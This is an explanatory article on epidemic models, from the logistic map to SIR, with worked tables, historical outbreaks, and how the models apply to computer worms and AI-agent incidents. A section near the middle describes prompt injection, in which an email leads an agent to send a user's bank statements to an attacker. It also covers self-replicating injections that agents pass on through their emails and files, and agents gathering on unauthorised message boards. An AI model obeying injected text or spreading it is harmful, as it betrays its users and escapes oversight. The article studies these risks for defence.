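# Epidemic models of early growth, from the logistic map to SIR, and how well they describe AI-enabled cyber incidents

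## What counts as an epidemic, in people and in software

An epidemic model is a short set of rules for calculating how many members of a population an infection will reach, and how quickly. Daniel Bernoulli built an early one in 1760 to argue for smallpox inoculation, and the models in common use are based on early twentieth-century work on malaria and other diseases. Security researchers have applied them to computer worms and, more recently, to attacks that pass from one AI system to another. Whether the models suit this new use depends on how the software spreads, so the terms must apply equally well to people, computers and AI systems.

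*Introduction to Epidemiology*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines an epidemic as an increase, often sudden, in cases of a disease above the number normally expected in that population and area. An outbreak is the same thing, usually over a smaller area. The definition puts no condition on the cause, and the same text describes diabetes and obesity, which are not contagious, as existing in epidemic proportion. By that standard, a wave of computer crashes is also an epidemic. In epidemic models, however, each case must be able to cause further cases.

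### An outbreak counted by hand

In an invented boarding school of 30 pupils, one pupil comes down with a cold on day 0. Anyone who catches the cold can pass it on during the next two days, then recovers and cannot catch it again. On each of those two days, an infected pupil has close contact with one of the other 29 pupils, picked at random, who always catches the cold if they have not yet had it. The table shows the average result at the end of each day, rounded to whole pupils.

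| Day | New infections | Total so far | Susceptible | Infected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 7 | 3 | 23 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 26 | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| 10 | 0 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
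| 11 | 0 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 26 |

*Susceptible* pupils can still catch the cold. *Infected* pupils have it and can pass it on, and *removed* pupils can no longer catch it or pass it on. The three groups always add up to 30.

The number of new infections per unit of time is the *incidence*, and the number of pupils infected at one moment is the *prevalence*. The *cumulative count* is the total so far, which never falls. People often confuse these figures. By day 6, 20 pupils had caught the cold, 9 could still pass it on, and 4 had caught it that day, so someone could truthfully report any of the three numbers as "cases".

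Early on, the number infected rises from 1 to 5 in three days. If growth is exponential, meaning the number multiplies by the same factor each day, the *growth rate* is r = ln(5)/3, or about 0.54 per day. The *doubling time* is ln 2 / r, or about 1.3 days.

The *reproduction number* is the number of infections one infected member causes over its whole infectious life. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, it is written R0. Here R0 is 2, one infection for each contagious day. R0 does not include time, so calculating the speed of spread also requires the *generation interval*, the time between one member's infection and the infections it causes. At this school, that is one or two days. If the two contacts came one and two weeks after infection instead, R0 would still be 2 and the table would still hold, with "week" in place of "day", but the doubling time would be nine days.

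Growth stops because too few pupils are still susceptible, a shortage epidemiologists call *depletion*. By the morning of day 6, only 14 of the 29 pupils whom an infected pupil might meet are susceptible, so two contacts produce 2 × 14/29 infections on average, or about 0.97. This average is R, the reproduction number under current conditions. Once R drops below 1, new infections don't fully replace the old ones, so the daily count falls. Four pupils never catch the cold because transmission ends before reaching them.

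The rule that each contact is picked at random from the whole school assumes *homogeneous mixing*, meaning that every member of the population is equally likely to meet every other. This assumption matters more than it seems to, because real pupils share dormitories and have friends, so they meet some pupils more often than others. According to CDC, measles and rubella have broken out in populations where 85% to 90% of people were immunised, partly because unprotected people tend to live near one another, in clusters that an average over the whole population doesn't show.

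### One wave, and when it ends

A model of an outbreak that rises and then slows can be even simpler than the school example. Pal and Bhattacharjee (2020), in *A Henon map for the transmission dynamics of COVID-19*, begin with only two groups, susceptible and infected. They ignore deaths and assume that each day's new infections are proportional to the product of the two groups' sizes. The result is the logistic map, which they treat as the simplest scenario for an epidemic. They call Ronald Ross's malaria model and the SIR model (for susceptible, infected and removed) "more sophisticated versions" of it.

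The two physicists limit their own modelling, including a forecast for India, to what they call Phase 1, in which daily cases grow, slow down and shrink to about a tenth of their peak or less. Phase 1 ends when daily cases start to rise again. Their examples from 2020 are New Zealand, where new cases fell to zero for some days, and Austria, where they stayed low for some weeks. This definition is awkward because nobody can date the end of Phase 1 until the next rise has begun.

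They also leave out the United States, because cases there surged again well before the first wave had finished. This choice is reasonable, but it shows that the template covers only a single wave under roughly steady conditions. A second wave requires something outside the equation, such as a change in people's behavior or, in software, an attacker releasing a new version.

### Catching it from each other, or from the same well

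Before choosing an equation, a modeller has to decide whether the cases infected one another, as in a *propagated* outbreak, or all fell ill from the same source, as in a *common-source* outbreak.

Measles epidemics are propagated, meaning they spread from person to person. In an outbreak in Aberdeen, South Dakota, between October 1970 and January 1971, cases peaked about every 11 days. That matches the incubation period of measles, the time from exposure to symptoms, so each peak was roughly one generation of patients, infected by the one before. In the textbook version of such a curve, each peak is also taller than the last until few susceptible people are left or control measures start to work.

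A poisoned well produces a different pattern of cases. If the villagers all drink from it on one morning, cases rise sharply and then fall more gradually, nearly all of them within a single incubation period. If the poison stays in the water for weeks, cases climb slowly and may plateau. Closing the well ends the outbreak once the people who have already drunk from it have fallen ill. Isolating patients, one of the main measures against measles, achieves nothing here.

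An infectious disease can cause an outbreak without spreading from person to person. In 2001, 22 people in the United States developed anthrax from letters containing its spores. Anthrax is infectious, but people do not catch it from each other, so the letters were the common source. Some outbreaks combine a common source with person-to-person spread. In August 1988, many of the 3,000 women at a music festival got shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, from a common source. Over the next few weeks, after they had gone home, several state health departments found further generations of cases among people who had caught it from them.

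Only the propagated kind fits the template, because its existing cases cause the new ones. At the school, twice as many infected pupils meant twice as many contagious contacts, so cases grew exponentially at first. Growth slowed as fewer susceptible pupils remained and more of those contacts were with pupils who could not be infected. At the well, the number of people already ill does not affect how many fall ill next, so the reproduction number is zero throughout. One can still fit an exponential curve to the well's first few days of cases and calculate a growth rate, but that rate has no predictive value.

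The shape of an epidemic curve alone is weak evidence either way. CDC warns in a lesson on reading these curves that real ones rarely match the textbook forms exactly, and that overlapping waves can hide the later peaks. At the school, every infection after the first came from another pupil, yet the daily counts form one smooth hump because generations only a day or two apart overlap. Tracing who was exposed to what, and when, gives better evidence.

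### The same choice in software

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Worms are propagated by definition, because each newly infected computer becomes a source of infection. Researchers have built at least one prototype worm that runs an AI model, as Mogensen reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (2026).

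A faulty software update does harm from a single source, like a contaminated well. The security company CrowdStrike sent a defective configuration file to its customers' Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file crashed machines that were online and received it during those 78 minutes. A machine that came online at 05:28 was safe, even if the others in its office had crashed, because the fault did not spread from machine to machine. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

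No machine passed this fault to another, so modeling it as a worm gives a nonsensical forecast even when the arithmetic is correct. Going from one machine to 8.5 million takes 23 doublings, and 23 doublings in 78 minutes give a doubling time of 3.4 minutes. At that rate, every Windows machine in the world would have crashed within another half hour or so.

AI systems present the same choice. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files and a web browser. It plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. A *prompt injection* is text that an outsider places in something the agent will read, and that gets the agent to do something its user never asked for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to answer the night's emails. One of the emails contains an attacker's misleading text, and the agent sends the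 user's bank statements to the attacker. Current language models are open to this because they enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, the text a model works from, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

Like a contaminated well, an ordinary prompt injection has a single source. One doctored web page may mislead every agent that reads it, but those agents don't mislead others. A *self-replicating prompt injection* also makes the agent pass the text on to other agents, which makes the outbreak a propagated one. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that it had found such injections in simulated environments, where agents copied the text into their own emails and files. The company compared them to a computer worm and saw no impact outside the simulated tools (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating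 Prompt Injections*, 2026).

Counting *hops* helps distinguish the two kinds of spread. A hop is one transmission in a chain, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of injections that travel in shared files, counts infection from the attacker's original file as hop 1. Contagion between agents starts at hop 2, so a thousand agents infected at hop 1 would all have caught the infection from a single source.

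Investigators cannot always tell which kind they are looking at. In 2026, large numbers of OpenAI's agents turned up on the same unauthorised message boards. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) noted in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that a hidden channel between the agents, common inputs to their tasks or independent discovery could each explain this, and that the gathering alone was not enough to tell which of these was the cause.

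### Host, contact, infection, recovery

For any software incident, then, four things need pinning down before the models are of use.

The host is whatever the modeller counts as one member of the population, such as a computer, an agent or perhaps a user account. The modeller also needs a test for whether a host is infected, and the choice of test changes the count. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, count an agent as infected only if the hostile text is saved in its permanent settings, takes effect at every restart and is sent to other agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* separately counts agents whose memory holds the attacker's goal and agents that also hold enough of the instructions to spread it. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first count was 98% of agents and the second was 71%. Only the second matches the meaning of "infected" in an epidemic model, since an agent that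 cannot pass the text on does not add to the spread.

Contact is any event that could carry the infection from one host to another. The hosts need not meet. Children have caught measles in a doctor's office after the sick child had left, from virus still in the air, and an agent can pick up an injection from a file its author finished with weeks earlier. Contact can also be unplanned. Wu and colleagues examined public set-ups for testing agents and showed that two supposedly separate test environments in one of them could exchange data over a default network connection.

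Not every contact causes an infection. CDC defines infectivity as the proportion of exposed people who become infected. Studies of AI agents report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of attempts that succeed, though they differ in what they count as an attempt and a success. Neither figure is a reproduction number, which also depends on how many others each infected person or agent exposes. A prompt injection that works nine times in ten will still die out if each infected agent exposes only one other.

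Software differs most from the cold at the school in how hosts recover. The pupils recovered once and stayed immune. Restarting a computer can clear a worm that sits only in working memory, but the flaw that let it in remains until someone installs a patch. The attack in *AgentWorm* is designed to survive a restart. Wiping an assistant's memory removes an injection, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that the next infected file can put it back. In the table's terms, such a host moves from infected back to susceptible and never reaches the last column. This keeps refilling the supply of susceptible hosts, so an infection that would have died out at the school can continue indefinitely.

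## The logistic map: growth and slowdown in one equation

Deleting the last column of the school's table gives the simplest epidemic model, in which hosts never recover. Every host is therefore either susceptible or infected, and the prevalence equals the cumulative count. Besides a starting value, the model has one parameter, the *step rate* a, which is the number of new infections each infected host causes in one time step when nearly all hosts are susceptible. If an infected host makes four contacts per step, each with a one in eight chance of infecting a susceptible host, then a = 0.5.

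Let i(n) be the infected fraction of the population at step n, so that 1 − i(n) is the susceptible fraction. Under homogeneous mixing, a fraction 1 − i(n) of each infected host's contacts reach susceptible hosts, and the rest go to hosts that already carry the infection. Each infected host therefore causes a·(1 − i(n)) new infections, and together they cause a·i(n)·(1 − i(n)). Adding these to the existing infections gives the logistic map, a rule for getting from one step to the next:

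i(n+1) = i(n) + a·i(n)·(1 − i(n))

The table shows a run with a = 0.5 that starts with one host in a thousand infected. Some steps are left out.

| Step | Infected | New infections in the step | Infected, as a multiple of the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.76% | 0.25% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 5.56% | 1.80% | 1.48 |
| 12 | 11.93% | 3.75% | 1.46 |
| 14 | 24.30% | 7.12% | 1.41 |
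| 16 | 44.64% | 11.14% | 1.33 |
| 17 | 57.00% | 12.36% | 1.28 |
| 18 | 69.25% | 12.26% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 87.93% | 8.03% | 1.10 |
| 25 | 99.52% | 0.47% | 1.00 |

The multiple in the last column is 1 + a·(1 − i). While i is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 + a, or 1.5, so growth is close to exponential. Multiplying by 1.5 at every step would infect 5.77% of hosts by step 10, while the map gives 5.56%, a gap too small to see in real counts. By step 18, the exponential forecast is 148% of the population.

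Incidence is proportional to i·(1 − i), so it peaks when half the hosts are infected. New infections then equal a/4 of the population per step, which is 12.5% here. The run comes close to this peak at step 17.

### The smooth curve and the time to its peak

The logistic map is a discrete-time version of the older, continuous logistic equation. For an infection, the equation is di/dt = r·i·(1 − i), where r is the growth rate. According to Bacaër (2011), in *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced it in 1838 to describe populations that grow towards a maximum, and estimated its parameters from the records of several countries. Other researchers rediscovered it only in the 1920s.

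The solution is easiest to see through the ratio of infected to susceptible hosts, i/(1 − i). This ratio grows exponentially at rate r for the whole outbreak, even while the infected fraction itself is levelling off. If the infected fraction starts at i0, then

i(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − i0)/i0)·e^(−rt))

Incidence peaks when half the hosts are infected, which is when the ratio equals 1. The time to the peak is therefore

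T = ln((1 − i0)/i0) / r

r must be ln(1.5), or 0.405 per step, to match the early growth in the table. The formula then gives a peak at 17.0 steps, while the map passes the halfway mark at about 16.4.

Setting r equal to a, at 0.5, gives a peak at 13.8 steps, which is too early. Bâldea (2020), in *Quantifying Inaccuracies in Modeling COVID-19 Pandemic within a Continuous Time Picture*, measured this error for daily steps. With the same rate in both versions, the continuous curve peaked about 2.65 days before the discrete one and at the same height. The gap hardly changed for rates between 0.07 and 0.42 per day, but it does depend on how small the outbreak is at the start. Bâldea began with about one person in 1,500 infected. With one in a million infected at the start and a = 0.5, the gap is nearly six steps, because the map's slower compounding has longer to accumulate.

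If an outbreak starts with one infected host among N, new infections peak after almost exactly ln(N)/r steps. With r = 0.405, the peak comes at step 17 among 1,000 hosts, step 34 among a million and step 51 among a billion. Doubling the population delays the peak by one doubling time, here 1.7 steps. The number of new infections per step at the peak is r·N/4, which is proportional to N. A network of a million machines therefore has a thousand times as many new infections at its peak as a network of a thousand, but its defenders have only twice as long to prepare.

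This also means that a rough guess at the number of vulnerable hosts is enough to predict when the peak comes, but the growth rate needs a more accurate estimate. With a million hosts, an estimate of r that is 20% too low puts the predicted peak more than eight steps late.

### A good fit for the wrong reason

*Logistic equation and COVID-19* (Pelinovsky, Kurkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the logistic equation with the first wave in six countries. If the equation holds, plotting each day's new cases against the total so far gives a parabola that peaks when the total is half its final value. The parabola accounted for 81% to 94% of the variation in daily cases in Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey, but only 55% in South Korea. Even where the fit was good, the growth rate varied widely from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 60% of the average in Austria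 and 70% in Switzerland.

The fitted final total for Austria was 14,700 cases, in a country of about nine million people. Even allowing for many unrecorded infections, nearly everyone was still susceptible when cases peaked, so a shortage of susceptible people is very unlikely to have slowed the outbreak. Restrictions on contact are a much more likely cause. The equation can still fit because the modeller chooses the final total to match the data, so that total reflects the slowdown whatever its cause. A worm that slows because administrators are installing a patch could produce the same curve.

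### Why the map's chaos is not a forecast

The logistic map is best known for behaviour that has nothing to do with a single smooth wave. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, studied it in a shorter form and listed the infected fraction of a population among its possible uses. To reach that form, first take out the common factor:

i(n+1) = (1 + a)·i(n)·(1 − a·i(n)/(1 + a))

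Then multiply both sides by a/(1 + a), and write u for a·i/(1 + a) and A for 1 + a:

u(n+1) = A·u(n)·(1 − u(n))

The outbreak is the same, but a population in which everyone is infected now has u = 1 − 1/A. May showed that every run settles at that value when A is between 1 and 3. Above 3, the run ends up cycling between two values, then four, then eight as A increases, which mathematicians call period doubling. Chaos begins at about A = 3.57, and the values then look random although the rule contains no chance.

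The map makes sense as a model of an outbreak only if a is at most 1. New infections, a·i·(1 − i), cannot exceed the susceptible fraction, 1 − i, so a·i cannot exceed 1. Since i approaches 1 late in the outbreak, a cannot exceed 1 either. The map's swings require A above 3, which means a above 2, so they are not evidence that a very contagious infection would make case numbers swing wildly.

With a = 1.5 and 80% of hosts infected, the map gives 104% at the next step. The susceptible fraction is then negative, so the following step subtracts infections and gives 97.8%. At A = 3.5, the infected share cycles through 54%, 116%, 70% and 122%. Hosts never recover in this model, so the fall from 122% to 54% cannot represent anything that happens in an outbreak.

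The error comes from double counting. During a long step, several infected hosts may reach the same susceptible one, and the map counts a new infection each time. This cannot happen in continuous time, because the number of susceptible hosts falls with every infection. *From discrete to continuous dynamics and back* (Krivine, Lesne and Treiner, 2004) points out that the continuous logistic equation can produce neither chaos nor a repeating cycle. *Global analysis of discrete-time SI and SIS epidemic models* (Li, Ma and Brauer, 2007) warns that stepwise versions of continuous epidemic models can show period doubling and chaos unless the step is small enough.

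May's first example was insects that breed once a season and whose generations don't overlap. Each step of the map is then one generation, and a crowded generation really can leave a much smaller one. For most infections, the modeller chooses the time step only for convenience.

### Choosing the step

Suppose an infection grows at a rate of r = 3 per day when nearly everyone is susceptible. For a step of h days, the simplest choice is a = r·h. The table shows the results for different values of h.

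| Step | a | A | Early growth over one day | Late in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 | 4 | ×4.0 | chaos |
| 12 hours | 1.5 | 2.5 | ×6.3 | passes 100%, then settles |
| 6 hours | 0.75 | 1.75 | ×9.4 | rises smoothly to 100% |
| 1 hour | 0.125 | 1.125 | ×16.9 | rises smoothly to 100% |
| 10 minutes | 0.021 | 1.021 | ×19.5 | rises smoothly to 100% |
| Continuous | – | – | ×20.1 | rises smoothly to 100% |

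A 6-hour step avoids impossible values, but the modelled outbreak still grows less than half as much in a day as it should. When a is 0.1 or below, the error in the growth rate is at most about 5%. If halving the step and running the model again changes the answer noticeably, the original step was too long.

When a comes from observed counts, it does not scale in proportion to the step length. Cases that multiply by 1.5 every 12 hours give a = 0.5 for a 12-hour step. For a 6-hour step, the growth factor is the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, so a is about 0.22 rather than 0.25.

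Another remedy is to change the infection term. In *On the global stability of the discrete-time epidemic models*, Slimani, Aylaj and Elaydi (2026) use an exponential for the chance that a susceptible host escapes infection during a step. In the notation here, that chance is e^(−a·i), so new infections are (1 − i)·(1 − e^(−a·i)). They can never exceed the susceptible fraction, however long the step.

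### Moscow in 12-hour steps

A forecast for Moscow in April 2020 shows how much can depend on the form of the map. In *Mathematical Modeling of the Spread of COVID-19 in Moscow and Russian Regions*, Koltsova, Kurkina and Vasetsky (2020) updated the number of cases every 12 hours and compared it with the official count once a day. They based the 12-hour step on a calculation they credit to the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, that one person in China infected another about every 10.9 hours.

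If that were right, a would be about 1.1 and cases would more than double at each step. But their fitted value for Moscow in early March was only 0.14. Their reason for using a 12-hour step therefore doesn't hold, but the step is still quite safe because a is far below 1.

They wrote the map in May's form, as y(n+1) = α·y(n)·(1 − y(n)/N), where y is the total number of cases and α is the growth factor, written above as A. They described N as the largest number of residents who could catch the virus. Yet in this form the total levels off at N·(α − 1)/α, which is about 74,000 cases when N is one million and α is 1.08.

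With a 6-hour step, N would have to be nearly two million to give the same growth and final total. The number of Muscovites who can catch a virus cannot depend on the time step, so N has no direct meaning. In this form, lowering α also lowers the final total, which Koltsova and colleagues treat as an effect of quarantine. Quarantine may well reduce the total, but in the original map a lower a only postpones infections, and the total still reaches 100%.

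They fixed their parameters on 7 April and ran four scenarios, with N from 300,000 to one million. The table compares the scenarios with Moscow's reported total.

| | 14 April | 18 April | 21 April | Forecast final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13,002 | 20,754 | 29,433 | – |
| N = 1,000,000 | 13,310 | 21,535 | 29,408 | 74,073 |
| N = 760,000 | 13,140 | 20,753 | 27,570 | 57,590 |
| N = 500,000 | 12,848 | 19,167 | 24,100 | 39,168 |
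| N = 300,000 | 12,612 | 17,413 | 20,393 | 26,027 |

After two weeks, the largest scenario was off by 25 cases, but this accuracy was little guide to the peak. The scenario predicted that daily cases would peak at 2,959 on 24 April, while the reported total had already risen by 3,570 on 19 April. On 14 April, the forecasts were within about 5% of one another, although their final totals differed almost threefold.

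The model was also more flexible than its two parameters suggest. Each Moscow scenario used three successive growth factors. In the largest scenario, they fell from 31% a day in early March to 17% a day from 1 April. The fit for China's completed first wave needed four growth factors, and the fits for Italy and Spain needed two logistic equations, one for the rise and one for the decline.

### Cleaning without immunity

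If owners clean a fraction g of the infected hosts in each step but leave the flaw open, these hosts become susceptible again at once, and the map gains one term:

i(n+1) = i(n) + a·i(n)·(1 − i(n)) − g·i(n)

Epidemiologists call this kind of model SIS, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. Slimani and colleagues mention gonorrhea and infections caught in hospital as examples.

The infected fraction stops changing when new infections balance cleaning, so that a·(1 − i) = g. This gives a plateau at i = 1 − g/a. Writing K for the plateau turns the equation back into a logistic map:

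i(n+1) = i(n) + (a − g)·i(n)·(1 − i(n)/K)

The early growth rate is now a − g per step instead of a, and the ceiling is K instead of 1. An infected host stays infected for 1/g steps on average, so R0 is a/g and the ceiling K is 1 − 1/R0. If g is at least as large as a, R0 is 1 or less and the infection dies out.

With a = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the plateau is 80%. The infection is still spreading at that level, with 8% of all hosts catching it in every step while owners clean another 8%. Raising g lowers the plateau, to 50% at g = 0.25, 10% at 0.45 and zero at 0.5. Cleaning at a rate slightly below this threshold therefore leaves a small, permanent infection, though it also makes the rise very slow. With g at 0.45, an infection that starts in one host in a thousand takes more than 90 steps to reach half the plateau.

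Setting g = 1 gives i(n+1) = a·i(n)·(1 − i(n)), which is the Moscow equation if N is the whole susceptible population. Taken literally, it describes people who are infected for 12 hours and can then catch the virus again. Its plateau would be the number infected at one moment, not the total number of cases.

Changing the exact infection term shifts the level of the plateau but doesn't remove it. Slimani and colleagues proved that, in SIS models with their exponential term and a population that renews itself, the infection settles at a steady level whenever R0 is above 1 and dies out otherwise. With a = 0.5 and g = 0.1, using the exponential term lowers the plateau from 80% to about 76%.

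### Immunity, delay, chance and contacts

A host permanently protected by a patch fits neither of the logistic map's two groups, susceptible and infected. The SIR model adds a third group for such hosts, so an outbreak can end before every host has been infected.

In the map, every newly infected host also becomes contagious at the next step. Pal and Bhattacharjee allow for late symptoms by adding a small term for the previous day's contacts. In their version, the outbreak grows faster at first and approaches its plateau more slowly. It starts faster because the added term creates extra infections instead of postponing existing ones. A pure delay slows growth, as the longer generation interval did at the school.

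Chance matters most at the beginning. The map turns one infected host into 1.5 and then 2.25, and its outbreaks never die out when R0 is above 1. Real infections come in whole numbers, and an owner may clean the first host before it infects any others. When steps are short, an outbreak that starts from one host dies out early with probability g/a, which is one in five for a = 0.5 and g = 0.1.

Contact structure can change the result far more than any of these. The product i·(1 − i) is correct only if infected and susceptible hosts meet at random. If 1,000 hosts stand in a ring and each contacts only its two neighbours, the infection spreads only from the two ends of an infected stretch. With a = 0.5 and no cleaning, it infects one new host every two steps, however many hosts are already infected. Reaching half the ring takes about 1,000 steps, compared with 17 when hosts meet at random.

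## The SIR and Ross models: recovery and carriers

In the SIR model, a host that recovers joins the removed group and stays there. This suits measles patients, who become immune, and computers that an administrator cleans and patches at the same time. Let s, i and z be the fractions of the population that are susceptible, infected and removed. Under homogeneous mixing they change as follows:

ds/dt = −β·s·i

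di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

dz/dt = γ·i

Here β is the rate at which one infected host transmits in a fully susceptible population, and γ is the rate at which infected hosts recover or get cleaned. The infection term is the same as in the logistic equation, except that the susceptible fraction is no longer 1 − i.

The equations come from two researchers in Edinburgh, Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. They were a special case of a broader theory, in which a patient's infectiousness and chance of recovery can both vary during the illness. The theory began in discrete steps, like the logistic map. With a step rate a, and a fraction g of infected hosts recovering in each step, the simple model is:

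s(n+1) = s(n) − a·s(n)·i(n)

i(n+1) = i(n) + a·s(n)·i(n) − g·i(n)

z(n+1) = z(n) + g·i(n)

The table shows a run with a = 0.5 and g = 0.25 that starts with one host in a thousand infected.

| Step | Susceptible | Infected | Removed | New infections in the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | – |
| 10 | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 85.6% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 67.4% | 13.3% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
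| 27 | 58.4% | 15.4% | 26.3% | 4.5% |
| 29 | 49.6% | 16.3% | 34.1% | 4.3% |
| 35 | 30.8% | 12.2% | 57.0% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 23.9% | 6.7% | 69.4% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 19.7% | 1.4% | 78.8% | 0.2% |

Because recovered hosts become immune, the infection dies out after infecting about 81% of all hosts. With the same two rates but no immunity, the share of hosts infected at once would level off at half.

### Growth, peak and final size

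An infected host stays infected for 1/γ on average and transmits at rate β during that time, so R0 = β/γ. Early on, s is close to 1, so the second equation becomes di/dt = (β − γ)·i. The growth rate is therefore r = β − γ = γ·(R0 − 1). If R0 is 2 and infection lasts five days on average, infections double every 3.5 days.

Prevalence rises as long as β·s is greater than γ. It peaks when the two are equal, at s = 1/R0. To find the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

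di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s)

Integrating from the start, where s is almost 1 and i almost 0, gives

i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0

Prevalence peaks when the susceptible fraction s falls to 1/R0, at a value of 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0. For R0 = 2, that is 1 − 1.693/2, or 15%. For R0 = 4, it is 1 − 2.386/4, or 40%.

The outbreak is over when i returns to zero. The removed fraction z is then the share of hosts that ever caught the infection, and s = 1 − z. Putting both into the same formula gives the final-size equation:

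z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

A more intuitive argument gives the same result. If a fraction z of hosts catches the infection and each infected host makes R0 infectious contacts, every host receives R0·z such contacts on average. If contacts fall at random, a host has probability exp(−R0·z) of receiving none and so escaping infection.

Since z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value and keep putting the result back in. For R0 = 2, a first guess of 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and the values settle at 0.797.

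| R0 | Susceptible when prevalence peaks | Peak prevalence | Total ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 6% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 98% |

With R0 = 2, R drops below 1 once half the hosts have caught the infection, but another 30% of all hosts catch it afterward. This happens because many hosts are infected at the peak, and they continue to infect others for some time, though each infects fewer than one other host on average.

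Kermack and McKendrick studied why epidemics end, and showed that an epidemic dies out while some people are still susceptible, even if the germ never changes. Two common explanations were that nobody susceptible remained or that the germ had grown weaker, but neither condition is necessary.

They also showed that the final-size equation holds however infectiousness varies over the course of an infection, as long as R0 is the same. Peak prevalence does depend on that variation. R0 was also 2 at the invented boarding school, where 26 of the 30 pupils (87%) caught the cold. The final-size equation gives 80%, and most of the difference comes from double counting within the one-day steps. But at the peak, 9 of the 30 had the cold at once, twice the share that the SIR equations give. This is largely because every pupil was contagious for exactly two days, whereas a constant γ means that some hosts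 recover almost immediately and others stay infected for a long time. An incident team that knew R0 exactly could still be wrong by a factor of two about how many machines it would have to clean at once.

### Why new infections peak first

In the run above, new infections peak at step 27 and the number infected, or prevalence, peaks at step 29. Prevalence keeps rising after new infections begin to fall, as long as they still outnumber recoveries.

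New infections are proportional to s·i, which is largest when s − i = 1/R0. For R0 = 2, this happens when 64% of hosts are still susceptible and 14% are infected. At that point, hosts are being infected at a rate of 17.5% of the population per infectious period and recovering at a rate of 13.7%, so prevalence is still rising. It peaks about 0.8 of an infectious period later, or four days later if infection lasts five days. The number of infected machines can therefore still be rising while new alerts are falling.

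### Working back to R0

After an outbreak, the final-size equation can give R0 from the total. Dietz (2009), in *Epidemics*, gives the version for a population in which some members were immune from the start. If the susceptible fraction falls from s0 to s1, then

R0 = (ln s0 − ln s1)/(s0 − s1)

In 1967, smallpox broke out in Abakaliki, Nigeria, in a religious group that refused vaccination. The group had 30 cases among 120 people. Assuming all 120 were susceptible, the formula gives an R0 of only 1.15. Eichner and Dietz later reanalyzed the outbreak using a detailed field report, including members' vaccination histories, and estimated R0 at 6.87.

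The share of machines infected on a network can likewise give a misleading estimate of R0. Suppose a worm infects 400 of 1,000 machines. If all 1,000 were vulnerable, R0 was about 1.3. If half were already patched, R0 was 4, and the worm infected 80% of the vulnerable machines.

### Thresholds and small epidemics

Kermack and McKendrick measured population in people per unit of area and assumed that contacts rise with density. R0 is then proportional to density, and an epidemic is possible only above the threshold density at which R0 equals 1. If the population is just above the threshold, the total number of infections is about twice the excess over it. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 hosts and 1,100 are present, the exact equation gives 194 infections. That leaves 906 hosts never infected, which is 94 below the threshold, after starting 100 above it.

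A worm that tries addresses at random fits this assumption, because it finds targets more often when more machines are vulnerable. An AI agent that emails ten colleagues does so whether the company employs a hundred people or a thousand, so its R0 doesn't depend on the size of the company.

Near the threshold, small changes have large effects on the size of an outbreak. In a population exactly at the threshold, a 5% increase in transmissibility can turn a few scattered cases into an outbreak that reaches more than 9% of hosts.

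Small epidemics are also where the SIR model meets the logistic curve. Dividing the first equation by the third gives s = exp(−R0·z), so the removed fraction grows as

dz/dt = γ·(1 − z − exp(−R0·z))

If R0·z is small, the exponential is close to 1 − R0·z + (R0·z)²/2. Substituting this gives a logistic equation:

dz/dt = r·z·(1 − z/K), with K = 2·(R0 − 1)/R0²

The growth rate r is still β − γ, but the ceiling K can be far below 100%. For R0 = 1.1, K is 16.5%, close to the true total of 17.6%. For R0 = 2, K is 50% and the true total is 80%. The approximation is useless for R0 = 4, where K falls to 37.5% but the true total is 98%.

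The lower ceiling does not justify the logistic fit for Austria's first wave. Levelling off at 14,700 cases would require an R0 of about 1.0008, and infections would then take about 850 infectious periods to double, or 16 years if each period lasted a week.

### The Bombay plague

Kermack and McKendrick tested their approximation on weekly plague deaths in Bombay between 17 December 1905 and 21 July 1906. Since most patients died, they treated deaths as removals. Under the approximation, weekly removals rise and fall symmetrically. Their fitted curve was 890·sech²(0.2t − 3.4), where t is in weeks and sech is a bell-shaped function that peaks at 1. The curve peaks at 890 deaths a week in mid-April and totals 8,900 deaths. Its early growth rate is 0.4 per week, a doubling time of 12 days.

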